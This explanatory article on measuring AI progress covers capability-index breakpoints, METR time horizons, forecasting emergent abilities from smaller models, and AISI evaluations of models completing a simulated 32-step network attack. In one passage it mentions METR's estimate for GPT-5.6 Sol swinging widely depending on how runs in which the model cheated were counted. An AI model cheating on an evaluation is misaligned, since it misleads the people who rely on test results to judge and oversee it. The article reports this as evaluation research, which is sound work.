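Epoch AI's analyses show that the index started rising faster in 2024, but they differ on the details. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses data from December 2021 onward, while the September 2026 analysis uses data from 2023 onward and fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning.

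| Analysis | Date of break | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Data from December 2021 | April 2024 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Data from 2023, by model type | September 2024 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

The April date comes five months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the change. The method may be responsible, because Ho and colleagues looked for the best place to bend a trend line. If the two pieces of the line have to meet, the line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the later scores. A break in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring. The two lines from the September 2026 analysis show how large this effect can be, since they cross in February 2024 when extended,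 seven months before o1-mini came out.

A broken line can also fit data that contain no break. Suppose an index scores 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 in five successive years, so its yearly gain grows by the same amount each year. A line that rises by 1.9 points a year until the middle year and by 6.1 afterward comes within 0.6 points of all five scores. Someone who fitted that line would conclude that the rate of progress had suddenly tripled. The smooth curve and the broken line differ noticeably only in their forecasts. Two years after the last score, the curve reaches 36 and the line reaches 28.

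Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict later scores, including a straight line, a broken line, an exponential and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the scores of the early AI models, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when they removed any single model, or any tenth of the data in the day-by-day version of the analysis.

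One study used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are strong evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence that it did so abruptly.

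WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training may not have targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may have been smaller in other fields.

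Ho and colleagues tried their test for acceleration on simulated scores. When the rate of progress doubled at a known date, the test usually detected the change within two to three months if the noise was moderate. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations with steady progress, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. In the actual data, they measured an acceleration by a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. The later analyses strengthen the case for an acceleration, though they reuse much of the same data, and the two lines in the September analysis are based on only 10 and 13 models.

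### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and record which ones each model completes. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A second fit puts a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

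Globaia, a nonprofit that visualizes global trends, says METR's series runs from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. That is 15 doublings in about seven years, or one roughly every six months. In 2025, however, METR's researchers saw signs that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four during 2024, which would make progress 75% faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at only 40% and dates it to October 2024.

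The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$). According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every four months, which matches METR's recent data. But both measures give a lot of weight to programming, so any error caused by developers' focus on it would affect both.

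The time horizon can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as less reliable because it has few tasks that long. Above that length, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data, so how a few runs are treated can change it greatly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. In June 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which equals a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Sol's score on the ECI was an ordinary 161.1, two points below the trend and slightly behind Claude Fable 5.

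For example, suppose each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.4, and the model completes half of all 16-hour tasks. If a more lenient rule raises that share to 80%, and raises the log-odds by the same amount at other lengths, the horizon grows by about 3.5 doublings, from 16 hours to about 180.

Even the reliable part of METR's data is consistent with more than one trend shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fitted four plausible curves to it. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

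### What an index can miss

The ECI is bad at detecting abrupt gains in a single skill. Suppose models suddenly learn to solve one kind of puzzle once their general ability reaches 155. Every model below 155 will fail the puzzle benchmark, and every model above it will pass. The fit will give the benchmark a very steep slope, and the index will still rise smoothly. A test whose problems are all equally hard could produce the same scores. So the index can show that a benchmark jump wasn't part of a general leap, but it can't show that the particular skill improved gradually.

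Some differences between skills are already visible. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and to fall short on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In such a model, a break in one ability wouldn't be averaged out. However, the extra detail adds uncertainty, since four of the model's ten runs settled on a different solution for where people rank.

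*General capability*, an online essay, raises the more basic objection that modeling assumptions determine the spacing of ECI scores, as they do with IQ. Replacing the logistic formula with another could turn a doubling of the slope into steady progress, or steady progress into a doubling, though it couldn't remove a true step.

The essay also points out that people choose benchmarks in response to the models they have. Researchers write new tests in fields where they expect progress, and developers then train for those tests. Faster progress on the index could partly reflect a closer match between what developers train for and what benchmarks measure. Popular subjects also get more weight. For example, Epoch AI includes both the original and the corrected version of FrontierMath, so many of the same problems count twice for any model with scores on both.

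A benchmark is also informative only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, describes the trade-off in its design: problems of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while varied problems cover a wide range with more noise. On a test of $n$ problems where a model's expected score is $p$, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly

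$$\frac{1}{\alpha_b\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 41 problems and a slope of 0.35, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.9 ECI points for a model that scores 50%, but 2.9 for one that scores 97.6%. Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 is therefore weak evidence of how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. If enough of the benchmarks in the index are too easy, a real leap at the frontier could go undetected until harder ones are added.

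Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's published tests, most of those benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. To check for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen earlier model and divides the slope after that model by the slope before it. This is simpler than searching for the best breakpoint, but the result depends on which model the company chooses.

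In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic's progress that drew on this internal index. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled. Its estimate was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. This could be a second break, after the one in 2024, but outsiders can't check it against public scores. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

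The same month, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that all six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI, fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

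## Could the jumps have been predicted from weaker models?

If a jump comes only from the way a test scores steady progress, careful measurements of weaker models should show that progress before the jump. Researchers should then be able to predict a larger model's score before anyone trains it. Such a forecast is a harder test of the mirage explanation than rescoring old results, because researchers who already have the results can try several metrics and curves and keep whichever one removes the jump.

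A correct forecast from weaker models doesn't prove that a jump was a metric artifact, because a real abrupt change can also be predictable if its causes are well understood. A wrong forecast may result from noisy data instead of a sudden new ability.

### GPT-4 and its programming score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. The company predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It assumed that

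$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the left side is an average over a set of problems $P$. Suppose a small model solves one problem 1% of the time, so that the negative logarithm is 4.6. If $k = 0.2$, using 1,000 times as much compute divides that number by about 4. The result is 1.16, which corresponds to a pass rate of 31%. A smooth law can therefore predict a large rise from a very low starting point.

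OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The company reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

But the method works only if every model solves every problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. So OpenAI excluded the problems on which a sudden first success would have been most surprising. It also predicted the average logarithm of the success rates, which isn't the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its ordinary average is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 10%.

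The report also describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a lower score.

### Sampling until something works

OpenAI published few details of its method. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to make similar forecasts with models they trained themselves. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded $r$ times, usually once or twice. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates near 0.001%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

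These estimates tend to be too high, because an early lucky success has a large effect. If the true rate is 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. PassUntil also can't be used on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the same kind of law as OpenAI, with model size in place of compute, to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the score of the largest. One forecast used a single curve for the whole test. The other used a separate curve for each problem, and also used the model's loss on the correct answer when successes were too rare.

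| Test and training data | Measured score | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper emphasizes the first forecast from separate curves, which was off by 0.05% of the measured score. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, a task where models identify films from emoji and earlier researchers had reported a sudden jump. The single curve did better on that task. With two methods and four results, the smallest error is weak evidence of how accurate the next forecast will be.

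The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. The experiment showed that small models make measurable progress that ordinary tests don't detect, but the largest model still scored below 6%, so the experiment didn't include a steep rise on any task.

### Tasks that improve faster than the law

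Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to learn an unusual rule from a few examples. Under their law, a plot of $\log(-\log(\text{success rate}))$ against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. On five of the tasks, the plot curved toward faster improvement as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even after 100,000 attempts, so some points were missing.

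This is a problem for the simplest version of the mirage explanation, whose formula for exact match gives the straight line for answers of any length. Hu and colleagues also prove that if each reasoning step follows the law at its own rate, the chance of getting all the steps right improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the overall rate. Errors that accumulate over several steps therefore can't explain the faster improvement.

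They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster. For example, suppose the first mechanism succeeds 0.7% of the time in a small model, and the negative natural logarithm of its success rate falls by 10% each time the model doubles in size. The second almost never succeeds at first, but the same measure starts at 20 and falls by 30% per doubling. The first mechanism does better for the first five doublings, and its curve predicts a success rate of 17% after ten. By then, the second mechanism succeeds 57% of the time. Both improve smoothly, but the small models' success rates show almost no sign of the later rise.

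A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better than the original law. The better fit is weak evidence because the new curve has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted these curves to tasks with accelerating progress rather than predicting the curves in advance.

### Finetuning as an early warning

PassUntil needs at least some successes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) looked for a way to forecast when a model does no better than chance. They finetuned models, or trained them further on examples of the task. These models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Finetuning on more examples moved this point earlier still.

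The researchers used this pattern to work backward. For each amount of finetuning data $D$, they estimated the loss $E$ at which scores start to rise, assuming that

$$E(D) = k\log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose, for example, that improvement starts at a loss of 2.2 with 4,096 finetuning examples, 2.1 with 1,024 and 2.0 with 256. If each further fourfold cut in data lowers that loss by another 0.1, a model with only four examples in its prompt should start improving at a loss of 1.7.

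Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, and it did on all four tests. By leaving out the more advanced copies, they also measured how early they could have made the forecast:

| Test | Increase in compute between forecast and first improvement |
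|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold |

Loss falls slowly as models grow, so an error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a difficult programming test that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They predicted that scores would start to rise once the loss was 0.15 lower, at about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would correspond to nearly a factor of three in model size, though less for smaller models. Nobody could check the forecast, because there was no larger Llama 2 model with the same training data.

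This method predicts when scores will start to rise, but not how high they will go. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, Snell and colleagues still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer, so the method's success doesn't show that the jumps are artifacts of the metric. The researchers don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has.

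### Predicting one test from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses public results for 77 models from 21 families instead of training new ones. Training compute is a poor guide to scores across families. In this data, Microsoft's Phi-2 solved 49% of HumanEval problems and the largest Llama 2 model solved 30%, although Phi-2 took about 37 times less compute to train, not counting the compute Microsoft used to generate training text.

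They therefore looked for combinations of scores on standard benchmarks that explained most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. They used these three numbers, $S$, to predict the error rate on another task:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{h}{1+e^{-(\beta^{\top}S+\alpha)}}$$

Here $\beta$ gives the weight of each number, $\alpha$ shifts the curve and $h$ sets its upper limit. The formula closely resembles the logistic one behind the ECI, but uses three measures of ability instead of one.

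Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 models that had used no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 that had used up to 75 times as much. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the 47 models already scored near 100%. The formula predicted steep rises on several tasks known for emergent abilities, including word unscrambling and questions in Persian, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. It was less accurate at predicting how well models would transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet. The formula had a much lower overall error than forecasts based on compute or model size in seven of the eight combinations of task and cutoff rule that the researchers compared.

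They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for mathematical word problems without written reasoning were somewhat off. This is some of the best evidence that apparent jumps can follow from gradual progress, because the researchers fixed the formulas before they saw the new models.

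However, the method needs a new model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on another test. It can show that a jump is consistent with progress on those benchmarks, but forecasting the jump before training also requires predicting the benchmark scores. When the researchers later applied the method to harder tests, they had to include stronger models in the fit and leave out tests on which every open model scored near chance.

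According to Berti and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used results on simpler tasks to predict emergent abilities, and found them harder to predict than other abilities but not completely unpredictable.

### How often does a simple trend hold?

Success on a few chosen tasks doesn't show how well forecasting works in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether scores followed

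$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed this trend closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose in an S-shaped breakthrough.

Even where a trend exists, it may not carry over to another experiment. In Gadre and colleagues' results, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as models got better at predicting text, while a second research group's models improved steadily on a version of the same test. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. The choice of text for measuring prediction error (loss) also mattered. On a test of conversational question answering, one set of training data looked better than another when loss was measured on web text, but worse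 when it was measured on computer code.

The 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure showed five irregular patterns, and only one of these, breakthroughs, involved sudden jumps. An S-shaped curve can also be smooth and predictable if the forecaster uses a suitable formula, as Ruan and colleagues did. Some apparent failures may be due to too narrow a range of models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group but a clearer one among Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods might help.

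Predicting an average over many tests can reduce the irregularity. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends by combining dozens of benchmarks. But predicting the average doesn't show which test will jump next.

Later work has tried to identify the conditions under which forecasts hold. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) proposes scaling laws for tests on which models write out their answers, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes laws that take context into account.

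### What goes wrong at the frontier

These methods are hard to apply to tests like FrontierMath Tier 4. PassUntil would need about 100,000 attempts to detect a success rate of 0.001% on one problem. If each attempt used Epoch AI's full budget of a million tokens, testing one model on all 41 scored problems could take about 4 trillion tokens, twice as many as were used to train Llama 2. Finetuning needs example problems with solutions, and there are few at this level. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may work less well on tasks that combine many skills.

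Training methods also change between generations. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used smaller models trained in the same way, and the models that Snell and colleagues compared differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Reasoning models were trained differently. Extending the ECI's earlier trend from September 2024 would have predicted a record of about 145 two years later, but the actual record was 167. Ruan and colleagues say their work doesn't cover methods that use much more computation while answering.

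Outsiders also need a series of comparable models to make this kind of forecast. Hu and colleagues trained their own, and Snell and colleagues used saved copies that OpenLLaMA's developers had released. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, data or training method. When a developer keeps such information and its smaller test models private, only the developer can make the forecast, and outsiders can check it only if the developer publishes the forecast in advance.

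### Explaining a jump after the fact

A smooth curve that fits a jump is much easier to find once the jump has happened. The power law that reproduces GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition uses only the smaller models' scores, but the formula was chosen after the result was known. Such a fit shows that steady progress could have produced the jump, but not that anyone could have picked the right curve beforehand.

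The same is true of the ECI's account of FrontierMath Tier 4. Suppose that in August 2025 a forecaster had put the best model's score at 5% and correctly assumed that the index would rise by about 15 points by September 2026. The forecast would still have depended on the test's slope:

| Assumed slope | Source of the slope | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | WeirdML | 15% |
| 0.21 | ARC-AGI | 55% |
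| 0.35 | Tier 4, estimated afterward | 91% |

All three forecasts assume equally smooth progress, but only the last is close to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. In August 2025, the Tier 4 scores were too low and too few to show which slope was right. The forecaster also wouldn't have known about the errors in the test.

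## If the underlying improvement is smooth, is the jump any less real?

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version to 80% in the largest one. Even if a smooth fall in the error rate on each digit fully explains that rise, the change would have been important to someone who wanted to use the model as a calculator, because the smaller version would have been useless to them and the largest one usually right.

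### When only complete success counts

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that some jumps turn into smooth curves under another metric, but argues that this doesn't make them less significant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it's still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, exact match measures what people care about, and a continuous score such as edit distance is only a proxy. Wei adds that researchers optimize for benchmarks, so the metric should reward the behavior people want.

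In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the jumps typically vary by 5 centimeters around their average height, raising that average from 90 to 110 centimeters raises the chance of success from 2% to 98%. Barak argues that many real tasks work this way because they require a series of smaller tasks to all go right. People often can't break a problem into those smaller tasks until they have solved it, so even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, they may not be able to predict which new problems the model will solve.

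The 2023 mirage paper does not rule out this view. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study that measures whether human judgment has thresholds.

The value of partial success depends on the task. A proof with one false step doesn't establish its theorem, but it still has some value if a mathematician can repair it or reuse part of it. A program that fails one unit test may need only a small fix, while a wrong sum is useless to its user.

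People may also start using a model suddenly even if its success rate rises smoothly. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes and checking a model's attempt takes 20. If the model succeeds with probability $s$ and the person redoes every failed task, the average time is $20 + 100(1-s)$ minutes. At a success rate of 15%, that is 105 minutes, so using the model wastes time, but at 25% it is 95 minutes, and the model becomes worth using.

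### Small errors on long tasks

Exact match and error rates diverge most on long tasks. The exact-match formula also applies to steps: a model that gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$:

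$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of success, $s$ is 0.5:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When a model's accuracy on single steps improves from 99% to 99.9%, its score rises by less than one point, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Each time the model halves its error rate, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the length of task it can complete doubles, while its accuracy rises by less than it did the time before. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that scores on short tasks can make valuable progress look trivial.

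Finishing a long task reliably is much harder than finishing it half the time. To finish a 69-step task 99% of the time, a model needs about 99.985% accuracy per step, so it must make errors about 69 times less often than a model that finishes half the time.

### How far models get in practice

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gave each word in a list a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

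Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Part of the difference may be that the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition.

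Accuracy also fell on later turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the longer text. It fell further as they inserted more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the longer text well but still made more errors when earlier answers were wrong.

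So errors were not independent. But self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes others more likely, begins only after the first error, as does drift between tokens, so it can't explain why so few runs reached turn 15 without a mistake. It matters more on tasks where a model could correct an error and continue, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the model needs to recover.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also let models handle much longer sums in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, four leading models of 2025 reached these lengths while still getting at least 80% of sums right:

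| Model | Longest sum | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.8% |

These models would be practically tied on a one-step test, but their longest sums differ in length by a factor of 18. The implied accuracies are rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. Real tasks also allow different plans and chances to correct mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider success on their test necessary, but not sufficient, for long real-world tasks.

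### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has scored one long task both by steps and by complete success. The task is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for two Anthropic models:

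| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6, which sounds like ordinary progress, but it was also the first model to complete an entire attack.

About four-fifths of the rise in the average step count came from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. So although the step count looks like a smoother measure of progress, it rose here mainly because of a few complete successes, not a small gain in every run.

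The formula for independent steps also fits these results poorly. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would finish about 22% of the time, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would finish about 46%. Both models finished less often, perhaps because some of the later steps are harder. Chance could also explain the difference, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

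In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

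Complete attacks matter to someone watching for danger because they show whether a model can already carry out such an operation by itself. Even a low success rate is worrying if an attacker can easily retry. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. However, the simulated network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an alarm might end the operation and prevent the attacker from trying again.

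The average number of steps completed can show that models are getting closer to a complete attack before any of them finishes one. Counting only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, although it typically got halfway. But a step count doesn't show how hard the remaining steps are. AISI also notes that it doesn't show whether a stalled model lacks a particular skill or can't sustain a long operation.

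### How much warning does a smooth measure give?

If a smooth quantity underlies a jump, planners can track it and prepare. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer extends this argument to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." If he is right, calling the change abrupt misleads planners, who may conclude that preparation is impossible or that a score of zero means the danger is still far away.

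Suppose a dangerous task has 100 steps, and the best model's error rate per step halves every four months:

| Month | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 12 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.625% | 53% |

An evaluator who runs the full task 100 times will probably see no successes in month 4 and about eight in month 8, which gives roughly eight months' warning before the model succeeds half the time. Someone who measures the error rate and knows how fast it is falling can forecast this from month 0, about twice as far ahead. Misjudging the length of the task changes the forecast fairly little. If the task really has 200 steps, the model succeeds half the time only about four months later.

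A mistake about the rate of progress does more damage. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, a measure similar to METR's time horizon. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If error rates halved at those speeds, the model in the example would reach an even chance after about 31 months at the slower rate or 18 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The measure had correctly shown that models were moving toward longer attacks, but AISI says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

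Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). She points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei agreed that a smooth proxy would be very valuable if it predicted exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Forecasts by Ruan and colleagues have since provided some evidence, though not for tests on which every available model still scores near chance.

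Any warning also depends on how much computation evaluators allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. They also let the models summarize earlier work and submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several tests, including FrontierMath and cybersecurity tasks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, to show what a well-funded attacker could achieve at the high end and what many more people could afford at the low end.

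A threshold score can also provide warning if the first models to cross the threshold are ones whose developers restrict access. In the 32-step attack, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. If that lag continues, defenders will have several months after a restricted model first completes the attack before a freely available one can. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

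### What the word "capability" hides

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, draw on physics for their stricter definition of emergence, which requires a new and simpler mechanism inside the network. A fluid, for example, has emergent properties because people can predict its flow from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt. If a program works only once its last part is in place, its performance jumps at that moment, but Krakauer and colleagues don't count the jump as emergence.

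Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, as a possible example of emergence. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, without needing a series of larger models to find it. But Krakauer and colleagues aren't certain that this qualifies. Another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses it to predict moves is weak.

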